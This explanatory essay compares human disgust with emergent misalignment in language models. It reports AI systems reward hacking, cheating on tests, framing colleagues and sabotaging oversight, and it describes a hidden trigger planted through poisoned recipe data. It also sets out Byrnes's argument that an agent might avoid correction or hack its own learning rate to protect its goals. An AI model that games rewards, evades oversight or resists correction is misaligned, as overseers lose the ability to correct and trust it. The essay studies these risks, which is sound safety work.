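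The closer a question was to the training data, the more harmful the answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73. Before the bad training it was only −0.07, so the pattern didn't come from the questions alone. The −0.73 overstates the relationship for single questions, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time and chose the layer of each model that gave the best result, though they also found the pattern in many other layers.

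Questions close to the bad-advice data also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something harmful. That can't explain the results for insecure code, where the researchers found no strong link between how close a question was to the training data and how open-ended it was.

The form of the examples also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by about half on average. Most of the test questions are requests for advice or opinions, so bad advice resembles the test more closely than insecure code does. This may be one reason bad advice usually causes more misalignment. But rewriting insecure code as advice also reduced misalignment, so resemblance to the test can't be the only reason form matters.

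Li and colleagues take these results as evidence against the persona account. They also told ordinary models to be evil, without any training, and found no consistent link between distance and harm. The correlation averaged −0.08 across four models, but it ranged from −0.66 to 0.69, and in one model, Olmo, the instruction produced the same pattern as the training. This comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the average suggests.

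A better objection is that different kinds of bad training seem to change different things inside a model. After Olmo was trained on bad medical advice, 4.5 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Removing the internal pattern associated with that training cut this to 1.3 per cent. If training on insecure code had produced the same evil character, removing the pattern from a model trained that way should also have reduced its misaligned answers, but they rose to 15.3 per cent.

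This counts against a single switch for evil, but not against characters in general. A model might adopt a reckless character more readily when a question resembles the training data. For example, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, rather than a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

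The model had apparently learned from the harmless recipes to limit the bad behaviour to certain contexts, as it would from the sensible answers about money in the worked example. But the behaviour still spread beyond cooking to anything connected with the sea, a theme that happened to separate the bad recipes from the good ones.

Some of the measured spread may have a simpler cause, which is that fine-tuning on almost anything can weaken a model's earlier safety training, even if the data doesn't teach it to act like a villain. Zhang and colleagues trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some.

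In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) mentions evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and says the reason for such broad generalization is still unknown.

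### Spread from reward hacking

In most of these experiments, researchers trained a model to imitate bad examples they had chosen. A more realistic worry is that a model discovers reward hacking on its own and then becomes worse in other ways. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested this by reproducing an Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, with open models. The results are in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026).

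The researchers gave models programming tasks with flawed scoring. In some runs, the prompt described the flaws and asked the model not to exploit them. In others, the model had learned about the flaws from about 70,000 artificial documents, such as blog posts and news articles. When the prompt described the flaws, all four models learned to cheat in most runs. When the models knew about the flaws only from the documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

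The wider effects were much less consistent. The overall score, which is the average rate of misaligned behaviour across six tests, was between 4.0 and 6.4 per cent in the four prompted runs that the researchers list as showing the most extreme behaviour. The table gives the scores for the document-trained models that learned to cheat. Its last column is the average of the five tests other than "Frame Colleague".

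| Model and run | Overall score | Frame Colleague | Other five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

The highest overall score therefore comes almost entirely from one test. A general turn towards bad behaviour should have raised the scores on the other tests too. The two runs of each model differed only in their random starting conditions, yet the Frame Colleague rate for Olmo 7B was 65 per cent in one run and 39 per cent in the other.

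To find out how much of this came from cheating, the researchers trained comparison models the same way but with the scoring flaws disabled. Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned than its comparison model. The result for Olmo 7B was less clear, because its comparison model had also become somewhat more misaligned. Training on the documents also made Olmo 32B and the larger GPT-OSS model more misaligned, before either had any chance to cheat.

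These low scores don't show that reward hacking spreads less readily than other bad behaviour. Olmo may be less prone to emergent misalignment than GPT-4o or Anthropic's models. When Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 32B on the original insecure code, its overall score rose by only about 4 percentage points. They also used a strict judge that counted only clearly malicious answers, which may have kept the scores low.

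Wang and colleagues found a similarly uneven pattern in an OpenAI model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks. The model scored 0 on their main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Cheating seems to spread more easily to other kinds of dishonesty than to behavior such as praising dictators.

### How the two patterns compare

The effect of similarity on disgust has a fairly close counterpart in language models. Fudge shaped like faeces puts people off, and a model trained on poisonous fish recipes misbehaves when someone mentions a fishing trip. In the overrefusal experiments, models also refused harmless requests less often as those requests became less like the harmful ones.

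But a model can generalize from one behaviour to another because of a resemblance that an observer can't see. Insecure code looks nothing like praise for a dictator, and if the persona account is right, they are similar only because the same sort of character might produce both. The fudge experiment depends on a visible likeness, whereas predicting a model's behaviour may require measuring its internal representations, as Li and colleagues did.

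Contagion is harder to match in a language model. People can treat two identical glasses of juice differently because they remember that a cockroach touched one of them. A language model given two identical prompts has no memory of where either came from, unless the text includes that history. The nearest equivalent is the control with legitimate requests, where models learned different lessons from the same code depending on the request that came before it. The equivalence is imperfect because the request changed what the models learned from the code, whereas the cockroach changed how people felt about the juice.

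Quantity also matters more in models. One brief dip was enough to spoil the juice, but Wang and colleagues found that broad misalignment appeared only when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, or three-quarters of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature did become more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, but the model's answers still looked normal.

The biggest difference is that disgust carries one reaction to new objects, while emergent misalignment produces new kinds of behaviour. Someone who feels sick at the cockroach also feels sick at the juice, but emergent misalignment is more like a person starting to tell lies after learning to dislike spoiled meat. A closer parallel is the way participants judged people with disgusting habits to be less moral. But those participants only changed their opinion of someone else, whereas a model that learns from a malicious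 programmer's code can begin to behave like the programmer.

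## Why do misplaced reactions persist, and what removes them?

A misplaced reaction matters less if ordinary experience soon corrects it. Fear often fades this way. Someone who has learned to expect a shock after a tone usually relaxes once the tone has sounded many times without one. Learned disgust has a reputation for lasting longer, for several possible reasons, not all of which could apply to an AI model.

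### Disgust after the pairing stops

Psychologists study this by repeatedly showing people something neutral just before something revolting, until the neutral thing becomes disgusting too. They then show the neutral thing on its own, which they call extinction, and check how far the reaction fades. *Is Acquired Disgust More Difficult to Extinguish Than Acquired Fear?* (Zeng, Lv and Zheng, 2021) cites experiments by Olatunji and others in which fear ratings fell during extinction but people still found the neutral thing disgusting.

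During extinction, most studies show the neutral thing alone only 8 to 10 times, so disgust might just need longer to fade. Zeng and colleagues therefore used 90 presentations. Their 28 students saw a square, a circle and a polygon. One shape came before disgusting pictures, such as maggots or dirty toilets, another before frightening pictures and the third before neutral ones. After extinction, fear ratings no longer differed significantly between the shapes, but disgust ratings still did. However, the students found the shape paired with frightening pictures about as disgusting as the one paired with disgusting pictures, so the remaining disgust was not specific to the latter.

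Recordings of the students' brain activity seemed to show the opposite, but they can't settle which emotion lasts longer. About 0.4 seconds after a shape appeared, the response to the "frightening" shape still differed from the response to the neutral one, while the response to the "disgusting" shape did not. Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that fear is harder to extinguish in the brain, but the responses to the frightening and disgusting shapes did not differ significantly from each other.

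*Is Disgust More Resistant to Extinction Than Fear?* (Mitchell, Coifman and Olatunji, 2024) combined 14 studies of learned disgust with 14 of learned fear and found that disgust was more resistant to extinction, which supports the usual view. Individual experiments still vary. In *Differences in conditioning using unconditioned stimuli evoking fear, disgust or both emotions*, disgust ratings fell most during extinction among people who had learned disgust, though their ratings also started higher than those of people who had learned only fear.

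*Shaking that icky feeling* (Engelhard, Leer and colleagues, 2014) suggests why disgust might last. Participants saw a neutral picture paired with a disgusting one, then saw the neutral picture alone. They stopped expecting the disgusting picture to follow, but they disliked the neutral picture as much as before. A second study used counterconditioning, which pairs the disliked picture with something pleasant. This reduced both the expectation and the disgust.

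The participants seem to have learned both a prediction and an evaluation. *Disgust memory enhancement extends to more accurate memory* (Matson, Moeck and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who gets food poisoning from spoiled meat and then avoids that meat. Eating good meat can correct the expectation of illness. But the person may also have come to find the meat disgusting in itself, and this kind of evaluation doesn't depend on expecting to fall ill again.

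Counterconditioning doesn't always remove the evaluation completely either. In *Acquisition and maintenance of disgust reactions in an OCD analogue sample*, a study of people with traits resembling obsessive-compulsive disorder, it reduced learned disgust but left a significant amount.

Physical contact may reduce learned disgust better than looking does. Bosman, Borg and de Jong (2016), in *Optimising Extinction of Conditioned Disgust*, tested this with 133 female first-year psychology students. The students saw photographs of pea soup and a sausage roll, one always followed by scenes of a woman vomiting and the other by scenes of glass-blowing. The researchers then asked one group to uncover plates of the real foods and take a bite. A second group watched a film of an actress eating the foods, a third watched her sit beside them without eating, and a control group did none of these things.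 All four groups then looked at the photographs for 15 minutes without the vomiting or glass-blowing scenes.

Disgust declined in every group, but the students still found the food paired with vomiting clearly more disgusting than the other food. On a scale from 0 to 100, those who had been near the real food were 18.5 points more willing to eat it than the control group. A week later, they also rated it 9 points less disgusting, and those who had watched the actress eat it rated it 13 points less disgusting. These later differences are less certain than they look, because the analysis appears to count each student twice, once for each of two photographs of the same food.

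Contact changed what the students said, but it had no detectable effect on the facial muscles that respond to disgust or on how many students ate the food when the researchers offered it again at the end.

Bosman and colleagues suggest that looking is not enough because germs are invisible. A person who expects a shock can tell at once that it hasn't come, but someone who looks at a bowl of soup for 15 minutes learns very little about whether it is safe to eat. If they are right, slow extinction is partly a sensible response to weak evidence, and a learner that could check for contamination directly would have less reason to unlearn slowly.

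### Condemnation that survives argument

If disgust persists when people have evidence against it, moral judgements based on disgust might persist when people run out of reasons for them. Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues reported something like this in 2000. They told participants about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. The pair use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer then challenged every reason participants gave for condemning the siblings.

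At first 20 per cent of participants thought that what the pair had done was acceptable, and by the end 32 per cent did. Many of the rest said they knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding, which means stubbornly keeping a moral judgement without being able to support it. They thought a flash of revulsion had produced the judgement and the reasons came afterwards.

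Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, reply that most people have good reasons, which the interviewer refused to accept. Their participants tended not to believe the story's claim that the siblings' relationship would come to no harm. Others thought that breaking a moral rule for fun is wrong even if nobody suffers. A participant who is told after every objection that no harm was done may give up the argument out of politeness.

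Royzman and colleagues therefore counted people as dumbfounded only if they believed the story was harmless and rejected the idea that breaking a moral rule is wrong in itself. Only 4 of 53 participants qualified. After the researchers interviewed those four about the inconsistencies in their answers, only one was still dumbfounded.

In *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues object that the interviews put people under pressure to appear consistent, the kind of social pressure that Royzman and colleagues had blamed for dumbfounding. They also doubt that agreeing with a reason shows that someone's judgement is based on it. In their own study of 110 people, 22 said that Julie and Mark had done nothing wrong, yet 12 of those 22 agreed with at least one of the reasons for condemning them.

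McHugh and colleagues also asked participants, straight after the story, to explain their judgement in their own words. They excluded only participants who had both written down one of the two reasons and agreed with it in the questionnaire. This left 52 people, 8 of whom chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Royzman and colleagues' stricter rule left only 14 people, none of whom chose that answer.

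Both rules are imperfect, because people may agree with a reason only because someone offers it, and they may also have a reason but not think to write it down. Dumbfounding probably happens, though to far fewer people than the original 68 per cent who still withheld approval. The judgement itself did persist. In McHugh and colleagues' study, 87 people rated the siblings' behaviour as wrong before reading the counterarguments, and 86 did so afterwards.

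Disgust may have little to do with this persistence. Royzman and colleagues describe earlier work in which people who were more easily disgusted were not significantly more likely to condemn Julie and Mark, whereas people who expected harm were. Dumbfounding is therefore weak evidence that disgust sustains a moral judgement.

### How a mistaken weight can stay at 0.5

Even when a reaction does lie behind a judgement, argument might not remove it. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes separates learning about the world from learning what to want or avoid. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gains a belief without any change in their desires, while someone who tries a new activity and enjoys it gains a desire. If disgust belongs with the desires, a convincing argument can change what a person believes about an act but leave their reaction almost unchanged.

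In the village example, the villagers had only met outsiders who were carrying rotten fish, and the weight for "outsider" had risen to 0.5. If the fish trade ends and outsiders now arrive with nothing that smells, the correct signal is 0, so the first meeting produces an error of −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.25, the weight falls by 0.125 to 0.375. It falls to 0.281 after the second meeting and 0.028 after the tenth. Under the simple rule, a mistaken reaction should therefore soon disappear if the villagers keep meeting harmless outsiders and keep learning from those meetings.

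If learning is off, the weight stays at 0.5 however many outsiders arrive. In Byrnes's account of compassion, learning is off much of the time. People update what they have learned about others' feelings only while an innate detector for other people, which responds to things like faces and voices, is active. The learned reaction still occurs at other times, so people can care about a friend who isn't there. Because learning is off at those times, they don't gradually learn that they could cheat an absent friend without feeling bad.

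The same arrangement would preserve a mistake. If the villagers' predictor learned only when the innate detector for rotten smells was active, meeting an outsider who smelled of nothing would never correct it.

The weight can also stay at 0.5 while learning is on. Byrnes proposes that for some bodily reactions, the brain can treat the predictor's output as if it were the signal, which he calls "defer-to-predictor mode". The thought of an outsider then causes some disgust, and that disgust counts as evidence that disgust was the right response. In the update rule, s equals ŷ, so the error is 0 and the weight doesn't change.

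Byrnes connects this with what the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander calls a "trapped prior". A person who is terrified of spiders may see thousands of harmless ones without becoming calmer, because each sight of a spider triggers the fear again and nothing in the brain separately signals that the fear was unwarranted. Byrnes adds that such a reaction may still fade, but this can take carefully designed exposure therapy.

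A partly trapped reaction would fade slowly. In one case in the table, nine-tenths of the signal comes from the villagers' own reaction and one-tenth from the harmless outsider.

| Harmless outsiders met | Learning on | Nine-tenths self-confirming | Learning off, or fully self-confirming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.488 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.281 | 0.475 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.388 | 0.5 |

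Counterconditioning works faster under this rule. If each outsider brings the villagers a treat, which counts as a signal of −0.5, the error at the first meeting is −1 instead of −0.5. The weight then falls to 0.25 after one meeting and 0.063 after two. But a single weight can't reproduce Engelhard and colleagues' finding that people kept disliking the neutral picture after they stopped expecting the disgusting one. That would take at least two predictors, one for the disgusting picture and one for the dislike, with only the first learning normally from the disgusting picture's absence.

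All the figures in the table assume that the villagers meet outsiders. If disgust makes them stay indoors whenever one arrives, they have no experience to learn from. Matson and colleagues note that getting away from something disgusting is also a relief, which makes a person more likely to avoid it next time. Villagers who approach only one outsider in ten will need about a hundred arrivals to make the progress they would have made in ten by approaching every one.

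Disgust can therefore persist because the evidence against it is weak, because the brain doesn't learn from that evidence, because people treat the reaction as evidence for itself, or because they avoid the experiences that would correct it. Only some of these causes have a counterpart in a language model.

### How easily trained habits come undone

A model whose weights no longer change is like the villagers with learning off. When developers resume training by fine-tuning the model, they supply the correct answers in the training data, so the model's own reaction can't replace those answers the way it would in a trapped prior. The model also can't avoid the examples it is trained on.

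This may be why some serious misbehaviour is surprisingly easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who identified the toxic persona feature, also found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples restored its normal behaviour. The original insecure-code dataset had 6,000 examples, so reversing the misalignment took far less data than causing it. Nobody has shown a comparable reversal in a person who has learned to dislike a food.

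Other habits lasted longer, more because of the training data than because of any resistance in the model. Overrefusal persisted when the harmless training examples had little in common with the harmful requests, and goblins reappeared in OpenAI's models because a later model's training examples contained them.

Some research suggests that training leaves lasting tendencies. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji and colleagues use "elasticity" to mean a fine-tuned model's tendency to move back towards its pretrained behaviour when trained further. They found that it was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. They think this happens because pretraining involves far more data than fine-tuning, so later training disturbs what the model learned in fine-tuning much more than what it learned in pretraining.

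Elasticity entrenches old habits rather than new ones. If it holds generally, a mistaken reaction learned from a small fine-tuning dataset should be fairly easy to remove, and so should a safety habit that developers added in the same way. A tendency learned in pretraining would be much harder to remove. On the persona account of emergent misalignment, the villainous character comes from pretraining, so good examples may stop the model from playing that character without removing its ability to do so.

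A reversal can also look more complete than it is. In the earlier worked example, bad medical advice had given a model a weight of 0.4 on a "reckless speaker" feature of strength 2, and a weight of 0.2 on a "medical question" feature of strength 1. Suppose developers now train it on sensible answers about money. The reckless speaker feature is active during this training, and because it is strong, its weight falls quickly towards 0. The medical feature is inactive, so its weight stays at 0.2. The model's output on questions about money drops from 0.8 to 0, but on medical questions it only drops from 1 to 0.2. A fifth of the original effect on medical questions therefore remains, and testing the model only on money questions would not reveal it.

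Real models can behave in much this way. Dubiński and colleagues' recipe-trained model passed the standard tests but misbehaved at the mention of a fishing trip. To know whether a habit has gone, a developer therefore has to test the model in conditions like those where it learned the habit, as well as in ordinary conversation.

### Agents that might protect their goals

A more capable AI agent might deliberately avoid corrective experiences, which current fine-tuning doesn't allow. So far, this claim rests on an argument about how such agents would reason, not on a finding about a trained model. Byrnes makes the argument about "brain-like AGI", which nobody has built yet and which would keep learning new desires from rewards as people do.

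He imagines a man several years into a project to prevent nuclear war and making steady progress. Somebody offers the man a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. The man will refuse, because he wants the project to succeed, and it won't if he stops caring about it. An agent with almost any goals for the distant future would have the same reason to prevent changes to them.

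Such an agent could protect its goals by controlling what it experiences. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to start craving cigarettes. He calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". An AI agent that foresaw how a reward would change its desires could likewise avoid situations where it would receive that reward. It could also act more directly, for example by hacking its own code to lower the learning rate, which is much easier than changing a human brain through surgery.

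The villagers who stay indoors avoid outsiders because outsiders disgust them. Their disgust survives as a side effect, which takes no foresight. The kind of agent Byrnes describes would avoid corrective experience in order to keep its reaction. That could make it much harder to correct than someone with a phobia of spiders, who may dislike the fear and go to a therapist.

Byrnes thinks this tendency is very strong but not inevitable. An agent may also have desires that lead it to accept or even seek changes to its goals. People resist brainwashing, for example, but they often welcome how they change as they grow older and, in their own view, wiser. Goal protection isn't necessarily bad for a developer, because an agent with good goals could protect them from a flawed reward, just as an agent with bad goals could protect its goals from correction.

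### Whether to keep correcting

Continued learning may not fully remove a mistake, because the signal may also be faulty. If the villagers stop learning too early, the weight for outsiders stays at 0.5, a mistake left over from the fish trade. If they keep learning from the faulty detector described earlier, which fires for one healthy outsider in five, the weight settles around 0.2, which is still too high.

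For people who are wary of strangers, 0.2 is at least an improvement on 0.5. Byrnes expects the consequences to be worse with a powerful AI agent, because it can search for flaws in its reward. If human approval is part of the reward, the agent could force people to approve, for instance by kidnapping their families. The longer its desires adjust to the reward, the better they fit the reward as written, including its errors. Stopping the updates prevents this, but also preserves any wrong generalizations the agent has already made. In Byrnes's terms, goal misgeneralization comes from failing to update desires, and reward hacking comes from updates that make them worse.

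Stopping also leaves the agent with goals that are hard to predict, because they will depend on what it happened to learn first and perhaps on the random numbers used at the start of training. Byrnes worries more that goals such as "human flourishing" are vague, and that new technology will create situations in which different parts of the idea conflict. A person can then consult their moral feelings again, but an agent whose desires no longer update may have nothing comparable to consult, and could extend the idea in ways that people would find plainly wrong.

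In a comment on the essay, a reader doubts that AI would be so different. The reader argues that models such as Claude can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions picked up from human writing and later training. The reader adds that much of human morality also comes from culture instead of innate feelings, since for most of history hardly anyone objected to slavery, even among people who saw slaves suffer every day. If so, an agent might extend moral ideas sensibly without human instincts.

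Choosing a good moment to stop may not resolve the dilemma either. Early stopping did help in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, where models usually learned the intended task first, but Byrnes doubts that good lessons generally come first. He compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading". Both require understanding what another person believes, but when a learner gets caught, the other person is immediately and visibly annoyed. He therefore expects the learner to pick up the second rule first, in which case stopping early would preserve the wrong one.

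Byrnes doesn't claim to have a solution. He finds it more promising to prevent particular updates in particular situations, as the brain may do with compassion, than to end all learning at once. Language model researchers have tried a method with a similar aim, which lets training continue but changes what the model learns from it.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

In inoculation prompting, developers train the model on examples with an added instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues' explanation is that a bad answer is less surprising when the prompt asks for it. They offer the same explanation for requests that ask for flawed code.

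The same thing happens in the village example if someone warns the villagers before each trader arrives and the warning alone already causes full disgust. When the smell comes, there is no error, so the villagers learn nothing about outsiders, an effect psychologists call blocking. If the warning produces only 0.6 of the reaction, the remaining 0.4 is split equally among the warning, the smell and the outsider, and the weight for outsiders ends at about 0.13 instead of 0.5. But the weight for the smell is just as low, so a careless warning would also stop the villagers from learning something useful.

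Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method in four settings. In one, they trained a small open model, Qwen 2, entirely on programs that cheat. A typical program was supposed to find the smallest prime divisor of any number but always returned 2, the right answer for the only visible test, which used the number 10. When the training prompts asked for code that would pass the visible test and fail on other inputs, the model cheated less afterwards and wrote correct programs more often. With two of the four prompts, it did better than before training, even though none of its training examples was an honest solution. The researchers think it still learned to follow instructions and write valid code from the cheating examples.

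A model trained on restaurant reviews made a mistake much like the villagers'. All the reviews that mentioned ambience were positive, and none of the others were. The model learned to rely on the mention of ambience, and its accuracy fell when the researchers reversed the pattern. Telling the model during training to give reviews that mentioned ambience a higher score recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions that named another feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse. The benefit therefore came from naming the misleading feature, and not just from using different prompts in training and testing.

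The wording of the instruction can matter a lot. In a third setting, a model trained to solve math problems from examples in which the user always proposed the right answer came to agree with users who were wrong. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this tendency, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. When the researchers trained a model on persuasive but abusive online replies, asking for a "very mean and disrespectful" response helped, but asking for one that would trigger a moderation system did not help.

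Developers can partly predict which wording will work by trying each instruction on the model before training and measuring how much bad behaviour it produces. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined, the correlation between this measure and how well the instructions worked was between 0.57 and 0.90. According to their mathematical sketch, an instruction should ideally bring out the unwanted trait strongly and leave the wanted one alone, which is also how a good warning to the villagers would differ from a careless one. In the fifth case, Qwen 2, none of the instructions produced any cheating before training, but some still worked, so the surprise explanation is probably incomplete.

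Later experiments found the same limit in other cases. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions meant to bring out bad medical advice or broad misalignment often failed, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings, and the best one told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". The safety training that makes a model refuse such instructions may therefore make it harder to inoculate. The instructions were also weak for some other traits, which the researchers had chosen because prompts can't easily produce them.

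Inoculation also doesn't prevent a model from learning the bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with an instruction that described the model as malicious and evil. Afterwards it behaved normally with no special instruction, or when told to be helpful, honest and harmless. But the instruction "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. Even "You write secure code" had some effect, so an ordinary instruction to a programming assistant could bring back some of the misalignment.

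Developers also have to know what to inoculate against. OpenAI could not have asked for goblins in its training prompts before somebody noticed that the reward favoured them. The method best suits faults that developers can describe but can't easily remove from their data or scoring, such as cheating on tests.

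## Where does the analogy break down?

Moral disgust comes from a body that can feel sick, a long evolutionary history and a community that teaches its members what to condemn. A language model has no body and a much shorter history, although it learns from text written by people with bodies and a long evolutionary history. These differences don't entirely invalidate the comparison, but each rules out some conclusions that it might seem to support.

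### Which process corresponds to training

Many writers on AI safety compare training with evolution. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) uses the comparison to explain how training could produce a system with goals of its own. Natural selection favours genes that leave many copies. It produced people, who plan and pursue goals, but they mostly want things like food, sex and friendship and rarely think about copying their genes.

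Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw a more alarming lesson. Once people understood reproduction, they used that knowledge to invent contraception. Yudkowsky concludes that even training on an exact and simple objective doesn't make the resulting mind pursue it. Soares expects an AI system's abilities to extend to many new areas quite suddenly, while its good behaviour fails to carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

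Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison between evolution and AI training. On the view he criticises, evolution slowly built a much faster learner, the human brain, and training will likewise build something inside a model that improves far faster than training can improve it. Pope thinks the human case depended on an unusual gap between evolution and learning within a lifetime. Animals learn throughout their lives, but most of what they learn is lost when they die (some survives, as many birds learn songs from older birds), and selection only slightly changes which genes are common. A training run has no such gap, because the weights keep what the model learned at every step.

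Training also makes more precise corrections than natural selection does. When someone dies of food poisoning, the death doesn't show which of their genes should have been different. A training algorithm estimates separately for each weight whether raising or lowering it would improve the result.

Turner, like Byrnes, thinks learning within a lifetime is a closer match to AI training than evolution is. If genes can't directly detect learned ideas, much of what people care about must form as they learn.

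Defenders of the evolutionary comparison can accept much of this. They need only show that an abstract drive can produce drastically new behaviour when circumstances change. People feared disease long before anyone could eradicate smallpox, and to an outside observer the eradication campaign might have looked like an entirely new goal. But the example also supports the other side, because someone from ancient Babylon would have understood why people wanted to be rid of smallpox. The old motive carried over to the new situation quite well.

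The AI equivalent of moral disgust also depends on whether training is compared to evolution or to learning within a lifetime. If natural selection altered the brain circuit for avoiding infection so that it responds to cheats, the equivalent is training that adapts part of a model to a new task. If each person instead learns to associate things with a fixed disgust signal, the equivalent is a reward that strengthens whatever happened to accompany it.

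Moral disgust may be very hard to remove if it is an inherited circuit, and it may form after a few experiences if it is a learned association. An argument about AI can't combine the most worrying part of each reading to conclude that a model will form habits quickly and then be unable to lose them. That conclusion would need evidence from models.

### What many generations of selection can do

Selection and reward do have some arithmetic in common. In the simplest model of natural selection, a gene variant that gives its carriers a fraction s more offspring multiplies its odds by 1 + s in every generation. If a share p of the population carries the variant, that share rises by about

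s·p(1 − p)

Selection for a variant has the same form as training's push towards a goblin metaphor that earns extra reward. A variant with a 1 per cent advantage takes about 920 generations to spread from 1 per cent of a population to 99 per cent, or roughly 23,000 years at 25 years per generation.

Over longer periods, selection can favour one small change after another. If people who showed disgust at cheats gained allies by doing so, selection could have adjusted the facial expression, and the situations that trigger it, until the reaction suited its new purpose. Moral disgust may be an adaptation of this kind, as Tybur and colleagues believe.

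Moral disgust may have evolved because it helped people condemn cheats. A model's refusal to explain how to kill a Python process need not have been selected for its usefulness. It can be a by-product of training on harmful requests, even if nobody ever rewarded the model for refusing that question. So if moral disgust is useful, that gives no reason to expect a stray habit in a model to be useful too. And if disgust is an adaptation for condemning cheats, it would be poor evidence that signals attach to things by accident.

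The contrast is weaker for habits that a reward favours, such as the goblin metaphors. To test whether a reward favours a habit, researchers could suppress the habit and score the answers again. If the scores fall, the reward favours the habit, and further training with the same reward will probably bring it back. If the scores don't change, the habit is more likely to be a by-product.

### Disgust learned from text

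A language model can also learn to associate disgust with wrongdoing from text alone, without any signal about infection. People often write about disgusting crimes and rotten politicians, and a model that learns to predict such sentences learns to connect disgust with fraud as well as with maggots.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked the model to write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, without using the word or its direct synonyms. They then averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and removed patterns common in unemotional text. They call the resulting pattern for each word an emotion vector.

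When Sofroniew and colleagues sorted the vectors into ten groups, "disgusted" fell in a group with words for fear and shock, such as "horrified" and "disturbed". "Indignant", "outraged" and "contemptuous" were in another group, with words for anger. This might suggest that the model's idea of disgust is closer to physical revulsion than to moral condemnation. But each word could belong to only one group, and the researchers mention other work in which disgust and anger overlapped.

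However, the disgust vector may already reflect reactions to how people behave, because most of the stories were about social situations, such as a student accused of plagiarism or a person whose partner has been taking secret phone calls. Hardly any involved filth or disease. Testing this would require comparing the vector's activity on stories about fraud and stories about spoiled food, which the study didn't do.

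The emotion vectors seem to come largely from pretraining. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the base model with the post-trained one on neutral questions and on emotionally charged ones, such as how Claude feels about Anthropic replacing it. Just before the answer, average activity along the "disgusted" vector was −0.008 in the base model and −0.010 in the post-trained one. Activity along the "brooding" vector changed most, rising by 0.040. These questions weren't chosen to provoke disgust, so the small change doesn't show that post-training has no effect on how a model reacts to disgusting things.

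A model can represent disgust without feeling it, much as a novelist can describe a character's nausea without being sick. The emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found apply equally to the user, the AI assistant and characters in stories. They mostly track whichever emotion helps predict the next few words, whereas a person who gets bad news usually stays sad for some time. The researchers take no position on whether a model can feel anything.

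The vectors can still affect behaviour. When Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly, it cheated about 5 per cent of the time with the "desperate" vector subtracted and about 70 per cent of the time with it added. Adding the "calm" vector made it cheat less. The researchers don't report whether the disgust vector affects moral judgements.

Anger may be at least as important as disgust when a model responds to wrongdoing. In examples from Sofroniew and colleagues, the "angry" vector became active when Claude considered a request for ways to keep young, low-income players spending on a game of chance, and when it refused to help make children addicted to a product. The researchers chose which vectors to display in these examples, so disgust could have been active as well. In people, Kayyal and colleagues found that judgments of what was immoral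 were more closely related to anger than to disgust.

Associations learned from text might also explain why cheating sometimes spreads to other misconduct. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes a hypothesis from the Anthropic study that Golechha and colleagues reproduced. The Anthropic researchers suggest that their model learned during pretraining to associate reward hacking with misalignment, so when it learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways. Adding a single line to the training prompt saying that reward hacking was acceptable helped prevent this, perhaps because it broke the association.

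A model that calls fraud disgusting may have learned this from people, so its reaction isn't evidence that one of its own training signals has spread to fraud. To show that a signal has spread, researchers would have to find a reaction that was weaker or absent before the model was trained on that signal. However, a model can also learn people's misplaced reactions, and a later reward could strengthen them.

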